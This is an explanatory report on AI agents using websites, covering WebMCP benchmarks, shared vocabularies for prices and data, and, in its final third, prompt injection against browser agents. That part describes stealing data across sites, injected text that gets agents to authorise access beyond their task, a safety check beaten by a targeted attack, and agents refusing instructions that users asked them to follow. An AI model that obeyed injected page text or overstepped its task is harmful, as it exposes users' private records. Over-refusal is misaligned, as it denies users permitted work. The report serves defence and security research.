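Nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) is much more detailed. Nekuda had a strong interest in the outcome, because it is a startup that helps websites add WebMCP tools, and Agentic Web News' *Nekuda's WebMCP bet* (2026) describes the standard as the basis of the company's strategy. In August, Nekuda ran 49 tasks on eight sites, using models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Agents with WebMCP succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. Agents that used screenshots, the DOM or the accessibility tree succeeded in 84 to 94 per cent and cost 3 to 11 times as much.

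In one task, which closely resembles the patient's errand, the agent had to book a haircut with a particular person at the earliest free time and enter the customer's details. The times and costs below are medians.

| Agent | Successful attempts | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with WebMCP | 6 of 6 | 15 s | $0.03 |
| Claude with screenshots | 6 of 6 | 117 s | $0.39 |
| GPT with WebMCP | 5 of 6 | 11 s | $0.01 |
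| GPT with screenshots | 6 of 6 | 44 s | $0.12 |
| Browser Use, with DOM and screenshots | 4 of 6 | 52 s | $0.34 |
| Stagehand, with the accessibility tree | 3 of 6 | 174 s | $0.19 |

Claude and GPT hardly needed WebMCP to make the booking, but it made them roughly four to eight times as fast, at about a tenth of the cost. Across the whole test, the cost advantage grew with task length, from 6 times for tasks of one or two steps to almost 12 times for tasks of eight to fifteen steps. A browser agent has to read the page again at every step, while a tool returns a short result.

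Agents using WebMCP failed all 21 attempts at one task, a guest checkout in an online shop, while agents using the browser succeeded in 14 of 27, including all nine attempts by GPT and Gemini with screenshots. The WebMCP agents usually gave up within 25 seconds, so the shop's tools probably didn't cover part of the process. A better model would not have helped, but an agent that could switch to the ordinary page might have finished the purchase.

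The eight sites had tools for nearly everything the tasks required, which is probably not true of sites in general. Site owners also have no good way to find out how well their tools work. At a W3C group meeting in August, recorded in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Yoav Weiss asked how a site could tell whether its tools worked well at scale and whether users had achieved what they wanted. Dominic Farolino suggested a broader reporting system outside WebMCP, and the group left the question open.

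### Do stronger models need the help?

None of these experiments used the models released since September 2026. Their results suggest that the accuracy advantage shrinks as models improve, at least on short tasks. GPT-5 searched the simulated shops as well through HTML as through MCP, and Nekuda's best browser agent was only about four percentage points behind its best WebMCP agents.

ComponentBench's *Model Comparison* also supports this, though less clearly. It tests seven models on 2,910 tasks, using four formats for observing a page. GPT-5 mini passed 87.0 per cent with its best format but only 49.0 per cent with plain screenshots. Gemini 3 Flash, the top model in every format, fell only from 95.2 to 85.4 per cent. But small models don't always depend heavily on the format, since GPT-5.4 mini varied by only 11 points. Longer tasks across several sites leave more room for improvement,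 but no published comparison has tested WebMCP on them.

The advantage in speed and cost should last longer, because a browser agent needs a separate model call for most actions, while one tool can combine a dozen actions. With GPT-5, the HTML agent took an average of 522 seconds per shopping task and the MCP agent took 94, even though their searches were equally accurate. As models get faster and cheaper for both kinds of agent, the ratio between them can stay the same while the actual amounts become trivial. In Nekuda's test, Gemini's median cost per task was 2 cents with screenshots and 0.4 cents with WebMCP. A company that runs millions of such tasks would notice the difference, but a patient who books one appointment would not.

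The clinic gains little from these savings, because the patient or the agent's maker pays for the model, while the clinic pays to build and maintain the tool. Cloudflare is trying to reduce the clinic's work with a preview that automatically adds WebMCP tools to sites. But according to Cloudflare's *Give any website a WebMCP interface*, the part that offers a site's own functions connects to the site's MCP server, which the clinic would still have to build. The clinic would benefit mainly from bookings that agents would otherwise have failed to complete, and there will be fewer of those as browser agents improve.

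## Do agents that understand text still need shared vocabularies?

A language model can match "physical therapy practice" to "physiotherapy clinic", so nobody has to publish a statement that the two classes are equivalent. Models can now infer much of what publishers would have had to write down under the 2001 plan. But there may be some things that no model can infer from a page, however good it becomes.

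"Semantic Web++" is an informal name for the view that some agents that understand text still need shared vocabularies. In the programming language C, `++` adds one to a number, so the name suggests the original Semantic Web plan with something added. Nobody seems to have recorded who coined it. Searches turn up no early use, but search engines often ignore plus signs, and the term may have circulated in talks or forums. Researchers with similar ideas write about "neurosymbolic" agents or "verified contracts" instead.

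In the most defensible version of the idea, the agent's model interprets language, and published data and tool descriptions supply facts that interpretation can't guarantee. For example, they could establish that two clinics mean the same thing by a word, that an insurer's list is complete, or that a patient has allowed a particular use of a medical record. Nobody would have to label whole pages, and most sites would publish only a few carefully defined facts.

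### Has meaning moved into the model?

The case against shared vocabularies relies mainly on history. In their survey *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025, revised May 2026), Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues argue that responsibility for supplying meaning has moved twice in three decades. In FIPA's systems, the agent platform supplied it through a central directory and messages whose purposes had fixed definitions. On the Semantic Web, publishers put the meaning into their data. Today's developers leave most data as it is, and the model interprets it. If they are right, asking publishers for shared vocabularies means returning to a method that has already failed.

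The Foundation for American Innovation reaches a similar conclusion, that meaning now "lives in the reader". Its example is Google's Open Knowledge Format (spring 2026), a folder of linked plain-text files. To use it, the office manager from the 2001 article would only have to add a document that probably already exists. But the format also includes a few conventions that let one team's agent read another team's files, so strangers still have to agree on some things, though much less than before.

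Petrova and colleagues support their history with publication counts from OpenAlex, an open index of academic work. Each count is the number of computer-science publications per 100,000 that matched a phrase.

| Generation | Main search | Highest share | Peaks across all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platforms | "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" | 43.6 (2003) | 29.2–43.6 |
| Semantic Web | "semantic web service" | 142.5 (2008) | 84.9–161.8 |
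| Language-model agents | "agentic AI" | 806.6 (January–May 2026) | 679.7–1,444.0 |

Agent research has boomed, but the comparison exaggerates the growth because "semantic web service" covers only one branch of Semantic Web research, while "agentic AI" is a fashionable label for almost anything that involves an agent. The counts also measure researchers' interest, which is poor evidence of where agents get the meaning of what they read.

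Petrova and colleagues go further and argue that each generation's failures follow from where it placed the work of supplying meaning. This explanation doesn't fit FIPA well. By their own account, FIPA failed on the open Web largely because its long, stateful conversations didn't suit a Web that handles each request separately, which has more to do with how agents exchanged messages than with where the messages got their meaning.

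For the Semantic Web, they call the main obstacle "an incentive failure rather than a technical one". Part of the reason is that putting meaning into data leaves the work to publishers. But schema.org also puts meaning into data, and it spread once search engines rewarded its use, so whether publishers do the work depends on the reward.

The claim is most convincing for language models. When a model interprets a tool's description, there is no proof that it has understood what the author meant, and that problem comes directly from leaving interpretation to the model. But the survey also lists seven "generation-invariant" problems, including discovery, payment and liability. Because these persist through all three generations, they can't follow from a choice that each generation made differently.

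The shift of meaning from data into models is also incomplete. Petrova and colleagues classify sixteen systems, eleven of them from the language-model era. Three of those eleven, including NLWeb and agents that use GraphRAG, combine a model's interpretation with formal structure. GraphRAG gives a model facts and summaries from a knowledge graph. Petrova and colleagues accept that the difference between meaning in data and meaning in models is one of degree.

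The survey that makes the best historical case against shared meaning in data still expects a good deal of formal description to return. It predicts a fourth phase, "semantics-in-verified-contracts", with signed tool descriptions and software that checks conditions before and after each call. By 2028, it predicts, at least half of publicly registered MCP servers will require signed descriptions, and enforcement will be a bigger problem than ambiguity. By the survey's own account, its theory is weaker if either prediction fails. The prediction about signatures is a poor test of a theory about meaning, because a signature identifies the author of a description but doesn't make the description clearer.

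### Personal data and the rules for using it

Hogan and colleagues think that today's "agentic" systems automate simple tasks but do not yet have real agency. They name five things that the siblings in the 2001 story, Pete and Lucy, would still need:

- full access to their own personal data;
- control over what their agents can use, and under what rules;
- agents that follow those rules while making decisions and acting on the Web;
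- agents that can do the same when dealing with other people's agents;
- reasons to trust the agents, which must be reliable, act in their users' interests, and be able to verify and explain their work.

Hogan and colleagues favour neurosymbolic agents, which combine neural networks, such as language models, with symbolic methods, such as rules and logic. They borrow AI's old distinction between "neats", who wanted elegant general theories, and "scruffies", who combined whatever worked. The 2001 article was mostly neat. They now think it too optimistic to rely on purely symbolic agents, or to trust a purely neural agent with important healthcare decisions. Two of the three wrote the 2001 article with Berners-Lee, so they have a stake in reviving its ideas, but they have given up its central technical assumption.

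Only some of the five needs call for shared vocabularies. Whether Lucy can get her mother's records depends mostly on law and on the companies that hold them, and an agent's reliability depends largely on its model. But control does call for shared vocabularies. Suppose the patient with the bad knee sets a rule that clinics may see a diagnosis but shops may not. A program can enforce the rule every time only if the data marks which items are diagnoses and the program can tell a clinic from a shop. A model could judge each request separately, but it might treat two similar requests differently, and the patient would have no simple way to check.

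*Towards Computer-Using Personal Agents* (Bonatti, Domingue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design built around this kind of control. The agent can use a browser, but it gets personal details from a personal knowledge graph, a store of linked facts about one person. According to *The EpisTwin* (2026), some researchers define such a graph by its shape, with the user connected to everything else, and others by the user's exclusive right to administer it, which matters more here.

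In one example, Sam is pre-diabetic and wants to cook Thai food for Jane, who is allergic to shellfish. Sam's agent checks his schedule, finds quick recipes without shellfish, and sends them to Jane's agent, which advises against coriander because Jane hates it. Some of the recipes call it cilantro. Sam's agent also flags recipes that could push his blood glucose above 180 mg/dL, the limit his doctor recommends. It suggests replacing the rice with cauliflower, but Sam refuses because the dinner is a special occasion.

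A language model can already recognize that coriander and cilantro are the same plant. But it can use Sam's glucose limit only if someone has recorded it, and a number without a unit would be dangerous. Jane's agent also needs rules about what it may reveal to Sam's agent. Bonatti and colleagues suggest writing these rules in the Open Digital Rights Language, a standard for permissions that software can check.

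They expect progress in three stages. Browser agents would first gain access to a personal knowledge graph, then send requests directly to websites instead of looking at pages, and finally work with other people's agents. For the last stage, they cite a "discuss then transact" model, in which agents negotiate in ordinary language and confirm the result as structured data. This is probably the clearest short description of Semantic Web++. But their paper is a proposal from a research seminar, with no working system or experiment. Hogan is also one of its authors, so the two papers don't independently support each other.

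Tim Berners-Lee's Solid project stores each person's data in a "pod", and applications must ask permission to use any of it. In *Charlie works for Bob* (2017), Berners-Lee imagined an assistant called Charlie with access to Bob's financial, health and social data. Bob trusts Charlie because it works only for him, so he shares more data, which makes Charlie more useful and increases his trust. Fortune (2023) reported that Berners-Lee had suggested a chatbot like ChatGPT could use pods this way.

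Charlie has been slow to arrive. Inrupt, the company Berners-Lee co-founded, says on its *Meet Charlie* page that it is working with selected companies and governments on a release. Others can sign up for a newsletter. It is also unclear how much of Charlie uses Solid. A contributor to the Solid forum thread *Maintaining LLM conversations in Solid* knew of nobody else building Charlie on Solid and doubted that Inrupt's own data wallets were really Solid.

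Inrupt's version would choose what to send to an outside AI service and disguise personal details first. In an account of a demonstration, Inrupt describes adding controlled inaccuracies to outgoing data, which somewhat reduces the quality of the answer. This could work well for advice, since the patient could ask about knee pain without giving an exact age or address. But a slightly wrong date of birth or policy number would ruin a booking, so an agent that acts for people needs precise data and strict rules about who receives it.

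Personal knowledge graphs have reached some consumers. Hogan and colleagues report that every Samsung Galaxy S25 phone runs one, using the RDF software RDFox. Phone companies also hold detailed, structured records of where customers go and whom they contact. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a startup, AutoAmerican, that asked US regulators in March 2026 to let customers have those records sent to intermediaries that owe customers a legal duty of loyalty. Nobody would have to annotate the records, but they wouldn't contain the patient's diagnosis or policy number.

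### From OWL-S to an MCP tool

The OWL-S service description of the 2000s was a forerunner of the clinic's tool for booking appointments. *On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services* (Polleres, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two generations. The table applies that comparison to the parts of a single service.

| What an agent needs to know | OWL-S | MCP tool |
|---|---|---|
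| What the service does | A profile using classes from an ontology | A name and a description in ordinary language |
| What to send | Inputs whose types an ontology defines | Field names, data types and allowed values, in JSON Schema |
| What comes back | Outputs whose types an ontology defines | A result, sometimes with a JSON Schema |
| What must be true first | Preconditions written in logic | Whatever the description mentions |
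| What will change | Effects written in logic | Whatever the description mentions, plus optional hints such as "read-only" |
| How the steps fit together | A process model | The agent's model decides |
| How to call it | A grounding in an actual message format | A standard function call over the network |

MCP tools still specify inputs fairly well, but they describe preconditions and effects only in free text. JSON Schema can require a policy number to be text, but it can't establish that the policy is current or covers this clinic. An OWL-S planner would have looked for confirmation of the insurer's cover, whereas an agent using an MCP tool checks only if the tool's description mentions cover or the model infers that it should check.

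This loss matters most when the condition depends on facts that the booking system can't check. If someone has just taken Thursday at 17:40, the clinic's server returns an error and the agent tries another time, so a formal precondition would prevent only one failed call. But if the clinic can't see whether the insurer covers the treatment, the booking can succeed even when it doesn't, and the patient discovers the mistake when the bill arrives.

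Polleres and colleagues also worry about transparency. When a model chooses between similar tools, or translates one tool's terms into another's, it leaves no explicit rule for a developer to inspect. If a call fails, the developer has no formal contract to show whether the tool or the model was at fault.

Polleres and colleagues don't recommend simply bringing OWL-S back. In the slides for their talk, they acknowledge that using complex logical reasoning to find services did not scale, and that hardly anyone supplied the formal descriptions. Language models now find, combine and translate between services in ways that earlier systems could not. The loss of formal descriptions of a service's effects is partly theoretical, because few clinics ever had an OWL-S description.

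### Stating what an agent can rely on

Suppose the insurer publishes its directory as a knowledge graph. The patient's agent asks for nearby physiotherapy clinics with evening appointments and gets an empty list. The insurer may not cover any, or the directory may be incomplete or call them "rehabilitation providers". Existing metadata gives the number of facts in the graph and the vocabulary it uses, but the agent usually can't tell from these why the list is empty.

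Payne, Tamma and Daga (2026), in *Discoverable Agent Knowledge*, propose an "Agentic Affordance Profile", a formal account of what a particular agent can safely conclude from a graph for a particular task. It has four parts:

- *Semantic expressivity* covers which ontology language governs the graph, and so what reasoning it supports, and how closely the data follows its own schema.
- *Task-relative grounding* tests whether the graph covers every concept in the task. If *S* is the set of concepts the task uses and *V*⁺ the set that the graph's schema covers, the graph passes when *S* ⊆ *V*⁺.
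- *Epistemic trust scope* covers whether the facts are consistent, which inferences hold, and which kinds of fact the publisher declares complete.
- *Agentic discoverability* measures how much of this an agent can assess from published metadata before it sends a query.

For the patient, the declaration of completeness matters most. If the insurer declares that its directory lists every clinic it covers, a clinic missing from the directory isn't covered. Without that declaration, the agent should treat the missing clinic's coverage as unknown. If grounding fails instead, the agent can look for a translation between "physiotherapy" and "rehabilitation".

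Language models can't replace the declaration, because an incomplete list doesn't show what is missing. But someone at the insurer has to write the declaration and keep it accurate, and few organisations did that kind of work for OWL-S. Payne and colleagues illustrate the profile with three graphs based on an ontology of academic conferences, and acknowledge that using it at scale will take more formal, computational and engineering work.

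Another proposal relies less on descriptions written in advance. Web pages already use links and buttons to show people what they can do next, a principle called hypermedia. In *Converging Hypermedia, Protocols, and Knowledge Architectures*, Ilin wants web resources to do the same for agents. The clinic's server could return the patient's appointment together with the actions available at that moment, such as rescheduling or cancelling for free. The day before the appointment, the cancel action would list the 40-euro fee, so the agent wouldn't have to find the rule in a separate policy.

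The W3C's Web of Things standards already work roughly like this for devices. A door lock can publish its current state, the actions it accepts and the events it reports, using terms from shared vocabularies. MCP tools also list actions and inputs, but without built-in links to such vocabularies. Ilin treats the two as variants of the same idea and sketches a system that combines them, but does not test whether agents perform better with it. Available actions and shared definitions are separate improvements, because a server can offer an agent the right "pay" button at the right moment and still leave unclear what the price includes.

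### Two clinics and one price

Suppose two clinics each publish a "price" field for a first session. North Street lists 72 euros, which is its full charge, including tax. Riverside lists 27 euros, which is what remains of its full 90-euro charge after an insurer pays 70 per cent.

The patient's insurer pays 70 per cent at both clinics, so the patient will pay 21.60 euros at North Street and 27 euros at Riverside. But an agent that sorts by "price" will choose Riverside.

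How much a model can infer from a number depends on the text around it. If Riverside's page describes the 27 euros as "your share after insurance", a good model will infer that the two prices aren't comparable. It may divide 27 by 0.3, on the assumption that the insurer pays 70 per cent, and get the full charge of 90 euros. But the page doesn't name the insurance plan, and an assumption of 80 per cent would give 135 euros.

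If the agent receives only `"price": 27`, it may flag the figure as a possible mistake because it is low. But a clinic where students treat patients might charge 27 euros. A better model will make better guesses and request clarification when needed, but it can't recover a fact that nobody has published.

A shared vocabulary could define `totalCharge` as the full amount for one session, including tax and before any insurance payment. It could define `patientShare` as what a patient pays under a named plan. The clinics would then publish:

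```
North Street   totalCharge    72.00 EUR
Riverside      totalCharge    90.00 EUR
Riverside      patientShare   27.00 EUR   plan: StandardCare
```

A simple program can now compare the two full charges without a language model. The agent still has to check whether the patient's insurer covers either clinic, because the definitions don't establish that. An office manager could also still enter 27 under `totalCharge` by mistake, but that entry would be plainly wrong and someone could correct it, whereas "price: 27" was only ambiguous.

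Suppose Riverside lies, listing a total charge of 60 euros but billing 90. The patient overpays even though the definition is clear and the model reads the number correctly. To catch the lie, the agent needs evidence from another source, such as the insurer's record of past bills. It could also ask for a binding quote before booking. The shared definition still helps in a dispute, because Riverside can't argue that it meant the price after insurance.

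### Who would pay for the definitions?

Models have made this kind of data much easier to write. WordLift, which sells structured-data services, describes a workflow in which models extract facts and suggest parts of an ontology, and specialists review them and resolve ambiguities. Latent Space's *Ontologies Are So Back* points out that schema.org and other established vocabularies are already in models' training data, so developers can ask for them in a prompt.

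But if a model can produce the labels from the clinic's page, the patient's agent can usually do the same. The clinic's labels then save some computing but add no information, and search indexes and page compilers can save much of that computing without the clinic's help. The clinic's own data is worth publishing when it contains something the page lacks, such as the plan that the 27 euros is based on, or when it commits the clinic to a price. Even if a model drafts the statement, only the clinic can supply the missing fact or make that commitment.

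Companies have the simplest reason to pay for definitions of their own data, because they benefit from them directly. A business whose sales and accounting departments define "customer" differently will have trouble with its own agents. *Ontologies Are So Back* describes demand within companies for two kinds of ontology, one for the main concepts of the business and another for its data sources. Shared vocabularies may well spread faster inside companies than on the open Web.

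On the open Web, agent makers could favour clinics that publish complete prices, much as search engines rewarded schema.org markup. Clinics would then publish the information that agent makers rewarded, and probably little else.

For physiotherapy prices, the patient's insurer may have a better reason to act. It pays 70 per cent of the charge, which is 63 euros per session at Riverside and 50.40 at North Street, so it saves money when patients can compare the full charges. It could require every clinic in its directory to publish `totalCharge` and check the figure against the bills it receives. One insurer could do this alone for its own patients, but competing insurers would have to agree on the definition to make prices comparable for everyone.

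## How can a web page turn an agent against its user?

If Riverside publishes a false price, the patient's agent may choose the wrong clinic. A web page can do much more damage if the agent mistakes text on the page for an instruction from the patient, a problem security researchers call prompt injection. The agent might then copy the patient's insurance records into a stranger's form, or cancel an appointment the patient wanted to keep.

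### Instructions and data in one stream

The harness gives the model the patient's request and the current page in one input. According to Chrome for Developers, a language model treats instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. The harness can label where the page begins and ends, and developers can train the model to respect those labels. But the labels are tokens too, so the model still has to infer from context whose words to act on.

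Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. When a patient types a surname into a clinic's form, a well-written program passes it to the database as a value that the database will never run. If a patient entered "delete all appointments", the database would store those words as a surname and delete nothing. Language models have no equally reliable way to mark text as data rather than instructions.

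Developers also can't train the model to ignore every instruction on a page, because an agent has to follow some of them to do its job. The clinic's form might require the policy number without spaces, or direct new patients to a different page. An attacker can write text that looks much like these instructions.

An attacker can plant hostile instructions on a site that someone else owns. Anthropic points out that any page, embedded document, advertisement or script could carry them, so an honest clinic could expose its patients to an attack through a review that someone else wrote. The attacker can also do this without choosing a particular victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which reaches every agent that summarises one of those inboxes.

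### What an attack needs

A successful injection can do serious harm when the agent has three things at once:

- untrusted content, such as a review or an advertisement;
- access to something private, such as the insurer's site where the patient is logged in;
- a way to send information out or to act, such as filling in a form.

If any one of these is missing, most of the danger disappears. An agent that reads only public pages, with no logins and no personal details, has nothing for an attacker to steal. An agent that never leaves the insurer's pages is unlikely to come across hostile text, and one that can only write summaries for the patient can't send the records anywhere. That last agent could still give bad advice, but the patient would have a chance to notice.

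Unfortunately, the physiotherapy errand needs all three. The agent has to read the sites of unfamiliar clinics, look up the patient's cover in the insurer's directory, and submit a form with a name, date of birth and policy number.

### Around the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, stops a hostile page's code from reading the insurer's site. But an agent that works across pages can read both sites, much as the patient can, so the hostile page only has to get the agent to copy information from the insurer's site.

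Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested how far seven products would let an agent cross this boundary. In late January and early February, they built simple web pages on two domains. One page might state that a fictional Alice likes cats, and another that she likes a different animal. They then asked each agent questions that it could answer fully only by combining both pages. Some pages were open in separate tabs, and others were embedded in a larger page with an iframe, the usual way to display an advertisement or a map from another site.

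| Product | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
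| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Four products could both read embedded pages from other sites and type into pages, which is enough to carry data between sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this in one of them, Atlas in Agent Mode. In their tests, an outer page stole data from a page embedded in it, and an embedded page stole data from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying in practice because sites with private information usually prevent other sites from embedding them, but many of them embed advertisements.

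In Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, the researchers found the preconditions for the attack but no injection that worked. They didn't try to write a sophisticated one, and simply asked the agent to do what the page instructed. Only Atlas complied. The study therefore demonstrates a theft in Atlas and shows that the other three lacked a safeguard, but it doesn't estimate how often a real attack would succeed.

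OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. This is a fair objection about how easily an attacker could fool the model, but it doesn't address the finding that once the model is fooled, the browser's same-origin policy no longer protects the user.

Some other results don't depend on hidden instructions. Near the end of the experiments, Comet could list seven animals that Alice liked, gathered from pages and conversations during the tests. If one of those pages had been false, its contents could have ended up in the list too. A patient who once visited a fake clinic site might later ask the agent for the clinic's phone number and get the fake one, because the agent stored the number but not its source.

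Claude for Chrome worried the researchers most. As a browser extension, it could run its own JavaScript inside any page, including embedded ones. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read passwords that a page displayed only as dots.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, while Anthropic did not respond. According to a later University of Washington account, Perplexity declined the report, and nobody yet has a clear way to fix these problems without giving up what makes the browsers useful. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky product and also the most limited, since it could only summarise a page's text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend avoiding agentic browsers for now. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work. The results apply to versions from early 2026, before OpenAI merged Atlas into ChatGPT.

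Other researchers found similar problems the same year. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) demonstrates data theft and confusion between login sessions in unnamed products. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes injected text that leads browser agents to authorise access their task did not require.

### What the attack rates measure

Anthropic publishes attack success rates in the system cards for its new models. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In November 2025, about 1 per cent of attacks on Anthropic's browser extension succeeded when an attacker program tried and combined known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even that rate as a meaningful risk.

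Results vary much more in tests on other kinds of agent. The table includes two sets of results from the security company Gray Swan, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, and an older result from VentureBeat.

| Test | Model | Average success per attempt | Success after many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks on coding, tool use and computer use | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 |
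| The same attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 |
| Trained attacker, coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 scenarios after 200 |
| Trained attacker, coding, with injection detectors | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.1% | 18 of 40 scenarios after 200 |
| Computer use through a graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% (first attempt) | 78.6% after 200 |

For the fixed test, Gray Swan collected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked on several models. Claude models did far better on this test than their rivals. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the other models, and 24 to 53 per cent of the time against most of the rest. Fable 5.1 failed mostly in computer use, the kind of task closest to operating a browser. Attacks on it in those tasks succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time after 15 attempts.

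A fixed collection of attacks measures resistance only to attacks that people have already found. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the same benchmark. The September version added 670 attacks, and the rate was 4.8 per cent.

The trained attacker is a program that improves with practice. Gray Swan trained it on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new models. The fixed coding attacks almost never worked on Fable 5.1, but the trained attacker eventually succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because a real attacker usually can't rehearse on the exact task and might be caught after repeated attempts.

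*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers (2026)* applies a similar approach to browsers. In its tests, a language model repeatedly rewrites the injected text to get an agent to carry data from one site to another. Anthropic's browser tests for Fable 5.1 instead reuse attacks developed against the older Opus 4.7. These attacks still succeed against newer models when the extra safeguards are off, but the tests don't measure what an attacker could achieve by developing attacks against Fable 5.1 itself.

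A test in which no attack succeeds is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if Anthropic's 129 scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, a true success rate of 2.3 per cent would produce no successes about one time in twenty. Attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test of the automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product, and it worked roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the time in a small sample.

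### One per cent, many times over

If each attack independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10 per cent for 10 attacks, 50 per cent for 69, and 95 per cent for 300.

Most pages contain no attack, so the risk per page visit is much lower. If one page in 1,000 carried an attack, which is only a guess, each visit would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a successful attack. An agent that read 30 pages a day would read about 11,000 in a year, and its user's risk for the year would be about 10 per cent. A single user might tolerate that, depending on what the agent could access. Among a million such users, about 100,000 would be victims each year.

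Real attacks aren't independent, though. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly have worked in every scenario. Attacks actually succeeded in 78.6 per cent of scenarios, so some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. An average of 1 per cent could similarly come from 99 attacks that never work and one that nearly always does, and an attacker who found that one would use it on everybody.

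### Defences that lower the odds

Developers can train a model on examples of injected text and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This creates no extra work for the clinic or the patient, but it can make the agent too suspicious. In the Washington tests, three agents refused to follow a page's instructions even though the user had asked them to. A more capable model also isn't always more resistant. The trained attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1, which Anthropic called its most capable model at the time, in 31 of 40 coding scenarios, but against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 in only 7.

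A classifier is a separate program that looks for signs of an attack. Anthropic runs some classifiers on incoming text before the model acts on it, and others on the model's outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both. Adding the checks on incoming text cut the trained attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.3 to 2.1 per cent of attempts, though it still succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Classifiers also require extra computing and raise false alarms. A classifier that wrongly stopped one harmless page in 200 would interrupt about one in seven tasks that involved 30 pages.

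User confirmation blocked many of the simple injections in the Washington study, because the agents asked before they acted. But it takes time and attention, and people don't always give it that attention. Earlier research on security warnings, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite, found that people don't reliably notice the warnings. It also found that frequent requests for permission make people less careful, so a patient who has approved nine harmless steps will probably approve the tenth without reading it.

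The user also has to confirm the action through a control that the agent can't click. A website's own "Approve" button offers no protection if the agent can press it, a weakness that *The Agent Clicks Approve* exploits. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest that browsers require real users to perform some sensitive actions through a part of the interface that agents can't operate. The browser could then guarantee that a person pressed the button, but not that they understood the request.

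None of this guarantees safety, and developers mostly admit it. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to Chrome's guidance for agents, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, the way language models work "makes it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". Later models are much harder to fool, but the evidence doesn't contradict either statement. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though it tests office work rather than browsing.

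### Limits outside the model

A browser can enforce some limits regardless of the model's output. The simplest is a list of sites that the agent may access during a task. If the list contains only the insurer and North Street clinic, an injected instruction to send the patient's records to a third site will fail, because the browser won't open that site for the agent.

This guarantee is real, but it covers only the sites that the list excludes. If the attack is in a review on North Street's own page, the agent can still send North Street more information than it needs, or change something on the insurer's site. A short list also makes the agent less useful, because a patient looking for a clinic doesn't know in advance which sites the search will turn up. Google's version in Chrome, Agent Origin Sets, limits the agent to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it's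 unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision. Claude for Chrome blocks the agent entirely from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

Permissions can also limit what an agent does within a site. A patient could give the agent a login to an insurer's site that lets it check cover but not change a policy. *The Agent Clicks Approve* cites an experiment that submitted the same action from a model twice, once with broad permissions and once with permissions limited to the task. The permissions determined whether the action went through. Narrow permissions would thus protect the patient even if the injection worked. But the insurer would have to offer such a login, and most websites give a visitor either full access or none.

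Other designs keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that makes plans. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. For the physiotherapy errand, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees the patient's request but no web pages. It writes a short program to find clinics, get their free times, check the insurer's cover, ask the patient to choose, and book.
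2. A reading model looks at the pages and fills in values, such as "Thursday 17:40". It has no tools, so it can't send or book anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. Before it sends the policy number anywhere, it checks a rule about who may receive it.

Even if a hostile review fools the reading model, it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never sees the review. This protection doesn't rely on either model spotting attacks, but it does require correct software and sensible rules.

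CaMeL can't guarantee that the values are true. The review might cause the reading model to return 18:40, or the name of a worse clinic, and the program would continue with the wrong value. The design also suits some tasks much better than others, because CaMeL's planner has to choose the steps beforehand, while a browser agent usually chooses what to click after it has loaded the page. The planner can include a call to a known booking function, but it can hardly plan the clicks for an unfamiliar date picker.

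Roesner and Kohlbrenner propose a separate, isolated agent for each site, with the browser tracking any information that passes between them. Trail of Bits urges developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents. Both proposals would restore much of the old protection, but they would also interfere with ordinary errands. For example, the browser would have to flag the transfer when an agent copies the policy number from the insurer to the clinic.

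### Are declared tools safer than pages?

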